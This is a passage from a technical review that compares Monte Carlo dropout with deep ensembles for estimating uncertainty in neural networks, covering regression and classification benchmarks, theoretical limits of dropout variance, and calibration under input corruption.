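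Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the higher RMSE to training on NLL, which requires fitting the variance as well as the mean. Their additional results mostly support this. Five networks trained on squared error had an RMSE of 1.61 on Energy and 4.49 on Protein, compared with 2.09 and 4.71 for the ensemble trained on NLL. On Yacht, however, the networks trained on squared error had a higher RMSE, 2.78 compared with 1.58 for the NLL ensemble.

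The same additional results show how much of the ensemble's NLL advantage over dropout comes from the learned variance. On Energy, a single network that predicted its own variance had an NLL of 1.61. Learning the variance therefore accounts for 0.38 of the 0.61 gap between dropout and the ensemble, and using five networks instead of one accounts for the other 0.23. On Naval Propulsion, the single network scored −5.65, marginally better than the ensemble's −5.63, so the extra networks did not contribute to the ensemble's large lead over dropout. The single network did worse than dropout on Boston Housing (2.55 against 2.46) and Concrete (3.22 against 3.04), and combining five networks brought the ensemble about level with dropout.

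Training time also differed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained each of their five networks for 40 epochs, or 200 in total. Mukhoti and colleagues say the copied dropout results also came from 40 epochs, but Gal and Ghahramani give the figure as 400 in a footnote. Even 400 epochs were too few. Longer training and a search over the settings lowered dropout's NLL on Energy from 1.99 to 1.21, below the ensemble's 1.38, and lowered its RMSE to 0.54. Tuned dropout has a lower NLL than the ensemble on four of the nine datasets and a higher one on five.

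That comparison is instead unfair to deep ensembles, because their figures still come from 40 epochs of training, and their RMSE of 2.09 on Energy suggests that the networks were far from fully trained. Later papers have repeated the mismatch. For example, *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) took its dropout figures from a 4,000-epoch rerun to make the comparison fairer, but reused the original figures for deep ensembles.

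The dropout error bars in the 2017 table are a smaller problem. They came from an early version of the dropout paper, and Gal and Ghahramani later reported that its standard errors were 4.5 times too large. On Concrete, dropout's RMSE of 5.23 ± 0.53 overlaps with the ensemble's 6.03 ± 0.58, so the two appear to be tied. With dropout's corrected error of 0.12, the ranges no longer overlap. Together, these results are good evidence for learning the variance, but they do not settle whether five networks estimate uncertainty in regression better than one well-tuned dropout network.

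### The 2017 classification comparison

For classification, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained their own dropout networks. On MNIST, they used a network with three hidden layers of 200 units and compared ensembles with the same number of dropout passes. The ensemble had better accuracy, NLL and Brier scores, and it also did better with two hidden layers or a convolutional network. Ensembles did better on SVHN too. Five ensemble members and five dropout passes need about the same compute for prediction, but the ensemble requires five times as many training runs.

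The ImageNet experiment tested ensembles without a dropout comparison because of the computation required. The error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, while negative log-likelihood (NLL) fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then 0.789. Five networks therefore achieved almost 90% of the improvement in NLL that ten did.

These tests used familiar kinds of image. The MNIST networks were also tested on unknown classes, using NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same format as the digits. The ideal response would be an almost flat distribution over the ten digits, with a predictive entropy close to 2.3 nats. The ensemble's entropy on letters rose quickly as members were added. Dropout's entropy rose much more slowly, and for some letters it stayed close to zero, which means that the passes were all nearly certain of the same digit. Both methods kept low entropy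 on real digits. The ensemble was also too confident on some letters, and its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

When networks trained on the house numbers of SVHN were tested on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, dropout again gave overconfident predictions and the ensemble was more uncertain. A third test, without dropout, used ensembles trained on the dog pictures in ImageNet and tested on the other classes. Uncertainty on these unknown classes improved as the ensemble grew.

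Another experiment tested a system that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The test set mixed MNIST digits with NotMNIST letters, so every answer to a letter was an error. Accuracy was measured on the cases that passed as the threshold rose. Suppose 950 digits pass a threshold of 0.9, all correctly classified. If 50 letters also pass, accuracy is 95%, but if 400 do, it is about 70%. In the experiment, dropout's accuracy remained low even at high thresholds, while the ensemble's was considerably higher.

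The evidence against dropout is more direct here than in regression, because the paper tested both methods on the same data and neither had a separate variance output. But it used a dropout rate of 0.1 on MNIST and reports trying only one other rate, 0.5, which it says performed worse. At 0.1, each pass keeps about 90% of the units, so the passes are likely to resemble one another. The paper does not report how the higher rate affected uncertainty on letters, and the best rate for classifying digits may not be the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

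They also present the results on unknown classes as histograms and curves, without an AUROC. A curve of accuracy against confidence depends on the overall level of confidence as well as on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a method lowered its confidence on every input without changing their order, fewer of the unknown letters would pass a threshold of 0.9 and its curve could improve, although its AUROC would not change.

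## Why the two methods react differently to unfamiliar inputs

Random dropout masks and training from separate random initializations can produce very different amounts of disagreement among predictions on the same unfamiliar input, even in a model with only two weights.

### A linear example

Take the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and suppose that every training input is (1, 0) with target 2. Training minimises squared error without weight decay. The gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is always zero, so $w_2$ keeps its random starting value.

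Each member of an ensemble learns $w_1 = 2$ but keeps its own starting value of $w_2$. All members predict exactly 2 at (1, 0). At (1, 3), a member predicts $2 + 3w_2$, so if the starting values of $w_2$ have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have a standard deviation of 3.

Now train one such model with dropout on its inputs at rate $r$, dividing the surviving values by $1-r$. Input $i$ contributes $w_i x_i z_i/(1-r)$ to the output, where $z_i$ is 1 with probability $1-r$ and 0 otherwise. Since $z_i$ has variance $r(1-r)$, the contribution has variance $w_i^2x_i^2\,r/(1-r)$. The masks are independent, so the variances add up:

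$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

Dropout training minimises the squared error averaged over masks, which at (1, 0) is $(w_1-2)^2 + \frac{r}{1-r}w_1^2$. At a dropout rate of $r = 0.1$, $\frac{r}{1-r}$ is 1/9 and the minimum is at $w_1 = 1.8$. The spread at (1, 0) is then 0.6, because on average 90% of passes predict 2 and the rest predict 0. At (1, 3) the variance is $0.36 + w_2^2$. If $w_2$ started at zero, the spread is still 0.6, so it does not distinguish the unfamiliar input from the training data. If $w_2$ started at 1, the spread roughly doubles.

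The reference is exact Bayesian regression with a prior standard deviation of 1 on each weight and a noise variance of 1. Training on $N$ examples reduces the standard deviation of $w_1$ to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ and leaves that of $w_2$ at 1. The table gives the standard deviation of the prediction, excluding noise in the outcome, with $N = 99$ in the Bayesian column.

| Input | Exact Bayesian | Ensemble | Dropout, $w_2$ = 0 | Dropout, $w_2$ = 1 |
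|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (1, 3) | 3.0 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| (5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The dropout formula doesn't depend on which weights the data determined. Dropout's spread grows fivefold at (5, 0) only because the input is five times as large. The ensemble members all predict 10 there, so if the true relationship levels off above 1, they are all wrong and the ensemble's spread doesn't reveal the error.

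Weight decay can also remove the ensemble's good result at (1, 3). Any amount of it shrinks $w_2$ towards zero in every member, because no gradient from the data opposes it, so after enough training the members' predictions agree there too. The example does not prove anything about deep networks, in which an unfamiliar image passes through many of the same weights as a familiar one and training can end at quite different solutions.

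Variation in an untrained weight can give a good warning but also make the prediction worse. If the outcome doesn't depend on $x_2$, the error of the five-member average at (1, 3) has a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt5$, or 1.34, whereas a model with $w_2 = 0$ gets the right answer. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that Bayesian averaging can fail under shift when linear dependencies among the training inputs leave some weights undetermined. The single most probable set of weights does not have this problem.

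### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

The dropout formula carries over to a network with one hidden layer if the outputs $h_i(x)$ of the hidden units take the place of the inputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i w_i^2\, h_i(x)^2$$

In a ReLU network, each $h_i$ is either zero or a linear function of the input plus a constant. Its square is convex, and so is a sum of such squares with positive coefficients. Along a straight line between two inputs, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the ends. If the dropout spread is 0.1 at two clusters of training data, it is at most 0.1 everywhere on the line between them, no matter how far apart they are.

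Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this for fully connected networks with one hidden ReLU layer and no dropout on the inputs. The limit follows from the form of the dropout distribution, so changing the optimiser, prior or regularisation can't remove it. Uncertainty can still grow beyond the clusters. For networks that also apply dropout to the inputs, they proved a weaker limit, that the variance at the origin can't exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surrounds it.

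Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so convexity is not an error in itself. Foong and colleagues therefore compared dropout with two references for exact inference, using a network with 50 hidden units and two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space. The first reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling weights from the posterior. The second was the Gaussian process that such a network approaches as its hidden layer grows infinitely wide. The two references gave almost the same results, and in both, uncertainty was much higher between the clusters than at them. Dropout showed no such increase, so the error comes from the dropout approximation rather than the Bayesian model.

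Extra depth removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that, at any dropout rate between 0 and 1, a network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function as closely as desired on a closed and bounded region. Their construction uses one part of the second hidden layer for the mean and another for the variance. When they trained networks directly on a target variance with a bump in the middle, the two-layer network could fit the bump, but the one-layer network produced an almost constant variance.

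The result again holds only if dropout is not applied to the inputs. With a single input variable and a dropout rate of 0.1, dropout sets the input to zero in a tenth of the passes, so those passes produce the same outputs for any two inputs. The network therefore cannot give two inputs clearly different predictions that both have very low uncertainty, however many layers it has.

In practice, nobody knows the correct variance, so networks can't be trained on it. Foong and colleagues trained deeper networks with the usual dropout objective and divided the standard deviation of the reference Gaussian process by that of dropout at 300 points along the line through the two clusters. A ratio of 1 would be ideal. Dropout was often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them. Adding layers did not help. In another experiment, with variational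 inference, they started training from weight distributions that already had the right uncertainty between the clusters, and training removed it, so the objective is at least partly responsible for the overconfidence.

These results matter most for problems with few input variables, such as maps, time series and searches over a handful of settings, where new inputs often fall between old ones. When the inputs are images with thousands of pixels, few new images lie on a line between two training images, so the theorem applies directly to few of them.

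### Regression across a gap

Foong and colleagues ran experiments comparing dropout with Bayesian references. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) ran a similar test in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* and also combined networks trained from different random starts.

One experiment used a one-dimensional task, a sine wave added to a random quadratic curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 and no training points between −0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 and 150 points. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, each with a dropout rate of 0.15. The benchmarks were a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with sampled weights, and their 95% bands widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout band kept nearly the same width everywhere. Noisier data made it wider overall, but no wider in the gap than elsewhere.

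In a two-dimensional test, the training data had a circular hole, and the target function oscillated rapidly inside it. No method could have predicted those oscillations, so the best available answer was a wide band, which the Gaussian process gave. The dropout network this time had 124 units in each layer and 10,000 training points, compared with the Gaussian process's 500. Its variance was again nearly constant, although its errors in the hole were large.

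Changing the random seed changed the dropout network's mean curve, but its uncertainty band stayed flat. The mean curves differed most where data were scarce, so when Djupskås and colleagues pooled the predictions from several seeds, the combined band widened in the gap and at the edges and looked more like the two benchmarks. The resemblance was closer when they trained the networks without dropout, which makes the pooled model close to an ordinary deep ensemble. This is direct evidence that training from different seeds can produce variation that dropout masks do not, though it comes from a visual comparison on one small problem. Pooling also requires training several networks, whereas dropout was attractive because it requires only one.

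The networks were also very small. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Gal advises that models with many parameters give better uncertainty estimates, with more spread away from the data, and that larger models need higher dropout rates. Networks with 1,024 units per layer did show a widening spread on the atmospheric carbon dioxide series, but those inputs lay beyond the data rather than in a gap. Djupskås and colleagues searched for good settings once and then kept them fixed, so the dropout rate was the same for 15 data points as for 150. They say the method needs further experiments before anyone can reject it altogether.

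The benchmark's uncertainty band also widens partly by assumption. The Gaussian process used a covariance function under which distant points are only weakly correlated, and *Deep Insights* describes this choice as a prior belief that uncertainty grows far from the data. The sampled Bayesian network used tanh units, while the dropout network used ReLU. These differences make the exact widths hard to compare, but a constant band is still a flaw where the errors are large.

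### Samples around one solution and separate solutions

For image classifiers, the best evidence on where the variation comes from is *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019), which compared networks by their outputs on the same images. Comparing weights alone would be misleading, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not the function it computes. Two networks with very different weights may therefore give identical answers.

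"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compares networks trained from different random starts with variants of each trained network. The variants were made by dropout, by random steps away from the solution, and by drawing weights from Gaussian distributions fitted to the last stages of training. The experiments used convolutional networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and some tests also used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In a two-dimensional map that places networks with similar predictions close together, the dropout variants stayed near the network they came from. Networks from other starts formed separate groups, and no variant of one network reached another group.

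Making a network worse is an easy way to change its predictions, so Fort and colleagues plotted diversity against accuracy. They measured diversity as the share of images that a variant and the original network label differently, divided by the variant's error rate. They also calculated how much disagreement to expect in two idealised cases. Suppose there are ten classes, the original network is 90% accurate and a variant is 80% accurate. If the variant merely changes some of the original's labels at random, the two differ on about 11% of images. If their mistakes are unrelated, they differ on about 28%. When both are 90% accurate, the figures are 0% and 19%.

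Networks sampled by dropout and the other local methods lost accuracy as their predictions became more diverse, whereas networks trained from a new random start made different predictions at about the same accuracy. The gap between the local methods and new starts was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks. The random starting weights and the random order of the data both made separate runs more diverse, but the starting weights had the larger effect.

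Fort and colleagues also measured disagreement on unfamiliar images by testing networks trained on CIFAR-10 on the house numbers of SVHN. They drew five networks by each method and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their predictions. Their formula sums the five divergences instead of averaging them, so only the ratios between their values are comparable with those of mutual information as defined earlier.

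| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random steps around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different stages of one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian around one solution, correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian around one solution, independent weights | 0.034 |

Networks trained from separate starts disagreed about 2.5 times as much as those produced by the most varied local method. The list has no figure for dropout, so the evidence for grouping it with the local methods comes from the maps and the diversity plots. Those plots applied randomly chosen dropout rates to a trained network, while MC dropout normally keeps the rate used in training. A well-chosen rate might do better than the typical point in the plots, but it would still produce variants of a single solution.

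More dropout passes can't make up for fewer ensemble members, because every pass uses a variant of the same trained network. A thousand passes measure very precisely how much those variants differ. But if the network confidently classifies an unfamiliar image as a cat because of a feature that most of its subnetworks share, most passes will do the same. A network trained from a different starting point may rely on another feature and predict a different class. In the experiments, adding local variants of each ensemble member brought some further improvement, so variation around each network and variation between networks are partly complementary.

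### Dropout spread and the amount of data

In 2016 Ian Osband raised a different objection, that with a fixed dropout rate the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. In the linear example, the spread at (1, 0) is 0.6 after one training example or a million, because the calculation does not involve the number of examples, $N$. The exact Bayesian standard deviation falls from 0.1 after 99 examples to 0.01 after 9,999.

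Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version. Duplicating every example in a dataset leaves the average training loss unchanged, and therefore the trained dropout distribution too, for any architecture and any loss. An agent that uses dropout to decide what to explore cannot distinguish an action it has tried once from one it has tried a thousand times with the same result. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely consist of exact copies. The lemma also assumes fixed weight decay, whereas the Bayesian derivation requires weight decay to fall as the dataset grows. However, the objection to dropout still applies in the linear example, which has no weight decay to reduce.

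What the spread does depend on is the network. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected part of Osband's original analysis using a linear layer with $K$ units, each with input 1 and the same weight $w$. With keep probability $q = 1-r$, the output has mean $wKq$ and variance $w^2Kqr$. If the target is $y$ and training minimises squared error, the best weight is $y/(1+q(K-1))$. For a target of 2 the spread then comes to:

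| Units | Dropout rate 0.1 | Dropout rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

At a dropout rate of 0.1, the model with 100 units has one ninth of the spread of the model with a single unit on the same data. Widening a network without changing its dropout rate can therefore lower its measured uncertainty even if it has learned nothing more. An uncertainty threshold that worked for the old network will not suit the new one.

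The reply to Osband is that the Bayesian derivation treats the dropout rate as a parameter to fit. *Deep Insights* shows that in linear regression, when the rate and the weights together minimise the variational objective, the best rate tends to zero as the data grow. The dropout distribution then collapses to a single point, as a posterior should when the data determine every weight. Gradient-based training can also learn the rate in deep networks, as in *Concrete Dropout*, although Osband and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee how close the result is to exact inference.

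Fitting the dropout rate fixes the problem at the familiar input (1, 0) but makes the uncertainty estimate worse at the unfamiliar input (1, 3). The same rate applies to both inputs, so the spread vanishes at both as the rate falls towards zero. In the exact posterior, uncertainty shrinks for $w_1$ but not for $w_2$. To flag unfamiliar inputs, a method needs uncertainty that falls where there are data and stays high elsewhere, but a single rate controls only the overall level.

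Fitting the dropout rate is not always reliable. Gal tested networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units at several dropout rates and compared the variational objective with the likelihood of test data. At two of three assumed noise levels, a better objective went with a better test likelihood. At the third, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, but the test likelihood was worse. With a thousand times as much data, the two measures agreed again. One of several explanations he suggests is that the dropout rate may be part of the model rather than the approximation, in which case fitting it this way is a mistake.

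Foong and colleagues found a practical example of uncertainty that fails to decline. They used active learning, which repeatedly labels the input about which a model is most uncertain. Their models started with five labelled points from the Naval Propulsion dataset, which has 14 input variables, and 50 more were added. The table gives the test RMSE after adding 50 points chosen this way and after adding 50 chosen at random.

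| Hidden layers | Dropout, active | Dropout, random | Gaussian process, active | Gaussian process, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

In active learning with one hidden layer, choosing training points by dropout's uncertainty tripled the error compared with choosing them at random. Deeper dropout networks did about as well as random choice, or slightly better, while the Gaussian process cut its error by about two thirds. Foong and colleagues found that dropout failed because it stayed uncertain about clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept sampling them and missed others. They used a dataset on which they had already seen active learning fail, so the result explains that failure but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

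### Is either method Bayesian?

The dispute over the rate became part of a wider one about whether MC dropout approximates a Bayesian posterior at all. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) make the strongest case that it does not, in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*. If dropout can remove each of $P$ weights, the masks allow at most $2^P$ different networks, and all the probability in the dropout distribution falls on those. In a regression with ten weights, they listed all 1,024 possibilities and found that none was the true model, which therefore had probability zero. All the Gaussian approximations they tried gave the true model a positive probability density.

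That test alone is too strict to distinguish dropout from deep ensembles. An ensemble of five networks would also fail it, because the ensemble puts all its probability on a finite set. A finite sample can still represent a continuous distribution well enough to make predictions.

More importantly, once training has chosen one set of weights, dropout can produce other networks only by setting some of those weights to zero. The dropout distribution has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one, and if the true posterior has several, dropout cannot move its peaks to match them. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that the peaks are an artefact of the design. They suggest viewing dropout as a change to the model that adds a prior belief that many weights are zero. On this view, the masks come straight from that prior and the data never influence them, which is essentially Osband's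 complaint.

Ghahramani, who introduced the Bayesian interpretation of MC dropout with Gal, later co-wrote a criticism of related theory. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found that the variational objective is ill-defined because a distribution made of isolated points cannot be compared with a continuous posterior using the usual divergence. The Bayesian interpretation is still taught, however. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial for engineers, presents MC dropout as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior that scales better than the alternatives.

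Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method, but an ensemble, like a Bayesian method, averages over networks that fit the data well. Because its members reach different solutions, their average may be closer to the Bayesian average than one taken over many samples around a single solution, even though nothing ensures that solutions appear in proportion to their posterior probability.

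Osband and colleagues prove that, in the linear case with Gaussian noise, an ensemble member is a true sample from the posterior if it trains on targets with fresh random noise added and its weight decay pulls towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. In the example with inputs (1, 0), these two changes to the plain ensemble give $w_1$ a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ and $w_2$ a standard deviation of 1, matching the Bayesian column. The plain ensemble matched that column at (1, 3) only because its starting weights happened to have the same distribution as the prior.

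Engineers need a method's uncertainty to rise in the right places more than they need the method to count as Bayesian. The Bayesian derivation would have been a reason to trust dropout on untested inputs, but it is in doubt, and dropout is known to differ from exact inference by a factor of ten in some cases. Engineers therefore have to test dropout on the kind of shift they expect before they can trust it.

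### Where ensemble members agree and are all wrong

Training ensemble members from separate starts makes them disagree only where the training data and network design allow it. At (5, 0) in the linear example, every member makes the same prediction because all have learned the same slope and the model allows only straight lines. Members of a deep ensemble also share their data, architecture and training procedure. Fort and colleagues found that even networks from separate starts were less diverse than networks with unrelated mistakes would be. If two classifiers with 90% accuracy made unrelated mistakes, both would be wrong on only 1% of images. Real members are wrong together more often, and averaging their predictions cannot correct the errors they share.

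Osband and colleagues describe an extreme case from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. If the agent has never received a reward, every member of its ensemble can fit the data perfectly by predicting zero. The members may also predict zero for situations the agent has never met, in which case nothing prompts the agent to explore them.

To address this, Osband and colleagues add a different fixed random network to each member's output. Training adjusts only the member's own network, so that the sum fits the data. The members still agree at the training points, but the fixed networks make them unlikely to agree away from those points. Osband and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent earns a reward only if it makes the right move at each of up to 60 steps. With ensembles of 20 members, only the version with fixed random networks worked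 on the larger grids. Pulling each member's weights towards their own starting values, which is enough in the linear case, had very little effect. They suggest that weight decay controls a large network's output only indirectly because the network has so many weights. These ensembles also trained on randomly resampled data, unlike standard deep ensembles, but resampling alone did not solve the problem.

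## Calibration as inputs are gradually corrupted

Ensemble members usually disagree more than dropout passes do, but the extra disagreement helps only if confidence falls by roughly as much as accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues ran the founding benchmark of calibration under gradual corruption in 2019, and researchers still followed its protocol in 2026.

### The 2019 benchmark

The image classifiers were a small convolutional network for MNIST, a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Another network, with three hidden layers, predicted clicks on advertisements in the Criteo dataset, which has 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. Ovadia and colleagues also tested text and genetic sequences, mostly on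 classes missing from the training data.

Ovadia et al. (2019) corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs in 16 ways, including Gaussian blur, at five strengths each, producing 80 altered versions of each test set. They rotated the MNIST digits or slid them sideways. On Criteo, they replaced categorical values with random ones with increasing probability, which roughly imitates a live service where category codes appear and disappear over time.

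The main comparison covered a plain network, temperature scaling, MC dropout, last-layer dropout (which switches off units only just before the final layer) and an ensemble of ten. Dropout predictions averaged 128 passes on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Criteo, and 300 on MNIST. Ovadia and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and dropout rate to maximize likelihood on unshifted held-out data, except on ImageNet, where they did no tuning. This matches the position of an engineer who can't see the future shift, but it means they chose the dropout rate for clean inputs.

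The table gives the median and upper quartile of each score over the corrupted versions of a dataset. A quarter of the versions score worse than the upper quartile, so that figure shows how a method performs when corruption does serious damage.

| Dataset and score | Plain network | Temperature scaling | MC dropout | Last-layer dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.037 |
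| CIFAR-10, ECE, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.292 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier, median | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.416 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier, upper quartile | 0.747 | 0.670 | 0.633 | 0.728 | 0.572 |
| ImageNet, ECE, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, ECE, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.123 | 0.053 |
| ImageNet, Brier, median | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.723 | 0.667 |
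| ImageNet, Brier, upper quartile | 0.914 | 0.899 | 0.922 | 0.896 | 0.835 |
| Criteo, ECE, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Criteo, ECE, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.136 | 0.141 |
| Criteo, Brier, median | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.379 | 0.366 |
| Criteo, Brier, upper quartile | 0.409 | 0.416 | 0.393 | 0.403 | 0.395 |

The Brier scores here must be sums over the classes, which range from 0 to 2, because an average over ImageNet's 1,000 classes could not exceed 0.002. The formula in the paper, however, averages over classes.

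Ovadia and colleagues conclude that ensembles perform best overall and that dropout consistently beats temperature scaling and the last-layer methods. The table supports the conclusion about ensembles for the Brier score, where they lead in five of the six rows. On ECE they lead in only three, and dropout leads in the others. The conclusion about dropout does not hold for the Brier score on ImageNet, where dropout is the worst of the five methods.

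### What the ranking hides

On CIFAR-10, dropout and the ensemble have almost the same median ECE, 0.034 and 0.037. At the upper quartile, dropout's ECE is 0.174, far above the ensemble's 0.110 and barely below the 0.180 of temperature scaling, which adjusts only one parameter. At the lower quartile, where corruption does the least damage, dropout (0.021) and temperature scaling (0.022) are slightly better than the ensemble (0.031). An engineer who tested only mild corruptions would therefore choose dropout, although the ensemble is much better calibrated under severe ones. The ensemble has a steadier advantage in NLL, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities. Its median NLL is 0.653, compared with 0.771 for dropout, 0.871 for temperature scaling and 1.120 for the plain network.

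ImageNet shows a different problem. Dropout cuts the median ECE from the plain network's 0.102 to 0.043 but raises the median Brier score from 0.733 to 0.754. Both can happen because the Brier score has three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}$$

In the decomposition of the Brier score, the uncertainty term depends only on how common each class is. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, and resolution measures how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. A less accurate model can be better calibrated and still have a worse Brier score. Suppose one model on a two-class problem always has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.1 and its Brier score is 0.34. Another model always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its Brier score is 0.42.

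An identity in Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, helps to explain why dropout runs this risk and an ensemble largely avoids it. For any labelled input,

$$\text{average Brier of the predictions} - \text{Brier of their average} = \text{variance of the predictions}$$

where the variance is a sum over the classes. For the four contradictory predictions 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, the average Brier score is 0.980, the Brier score of the averaged prediction is 0.5, and the variance is 0.480. Since variance is never negative, an ensemble is at least as good as its average member on any data, corrupted or clean. Its members are ordinary networks, so it should normally beat an ordinary network too.

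The identity also applies to dropout passes, but each pass runs a network with some units missing. If the full network scores 0.73, the average pass scores 0.80 and the variance is 0.05, MC dropout scores 0.75. Averaging then removes 0.05 of the 0.07 that the missing units added to the score. The dropout rate was not tuned on ImageNet, which may have made this worse, so the result is weak evidence about what well-tuned dropout could achieve there.

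When Ovadia and colleagues randomised a growing share of Criteo's categorical values, dropout overtook the ensemble on Brier score at about 60%. Dropout also had the lowest ECE at both the median and the upper quartile. When they split the Brier score into its parts, the ensemble's resolution fell faster than any other method's, while dropout's resolution and reliability both declined more slowly. A possible reason is that dropout training makes a network rely less on any one unit, and hence perhaps on any one feature, but they did not test this.

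Dropout's lead has limited practical value because it appears where every method's probabilities are poor. About 25% of the Criteo examples are clicks, and predicting a click probability of 0.25 for every example would give a Brier score of 0.375. The ensemble's median of 0.366 and dropout's 0.373 are barely better than that, and every method's upper quartile is worse. The features may still help to rank the advertisements, since most of the worsening in the Brier score comes from reliability. Temperature scaling fitted on clean data had a worse Brier score than the plain network at all three quartiles.

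The methods ranked differently again on MNIST. Stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a mean and a spread for each weight, had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet, and it performed poorly on Criteo. They warn that rankings on MNIST do not indicate rankings on other datasets, which also makes the 2017 digit experiments weaker evidence about larger networks.

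### When the order depends on the network or the severity

In later experiments outside photography, again neither method was consistently better calibrated. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compared ten dropout passes with four-member ensembles on heart-sound recordings that contained four types of noise at several severities. The ensemble had the lower average ECE with a network called HMS-Net (0.314 against 0.328), but dropout did with a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sequence in both directions (0.210 against 0.222). Each ranking held at every noise type and severity, so it came from the architecture rather than a particular kind of noise. The differences are small relative to the errors, and neither method brought average ECE below 0.2. The ensemble members were also trained on different folds, or splits, of the training data, which is not the usual way to build a deep ensemble.

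*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) also found that the ranking of the two methods changed with the severity of the shift, but in the opposite direction to Criteo. It measured how well total predicted variance ranked the errors on regression data generated with strong, moderate and mild shift. For an ensemble of five networks, the rank correlation between variance and error was 0.83 under strong shift but only about 0.04 under moderate and mild shift, probably because the networks had converged on nearly the same function and their remaining disagreement was unrelated to their errors. Dropout's correlation stayed between about 0.21 and 0.45 at all three levels, because random masks keep producing variation even when separately trained networks agree.

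Correlation with error is different from calibration, and the ensemble in that experiment had no learned noise variance. The result is still a useful warning against relying on ensemble disagreement under mild shifts.

### A rerun with five seeds

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 part of the benchmark with an 18-layer residual network. They used four ensemble members and four dropout passes at a dropout rate of 0.1, so both methods needed four passes per prediction. They trained each model for 75 epochs and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They tested shifted data only at the strongest level of corruption, so their errors are larger than the 2019 quartiles, which cover all levels.

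| Measure | Single network | MC dropout | Ensemble of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, accuracy | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Clean, ECE | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Clean, disagreement (nats) | – | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Corrupted, accuracy | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.575 |
| Corrupted, ECE | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Corrupted, NLL | 2.545 | 2.054 | 1.682 |
| Corrupted, predictive entropy (nats) | 0.327 | 0.449 | 0.593 |
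| Corrupted, disagreement (nats) | – | 0.088 | 0.176 |

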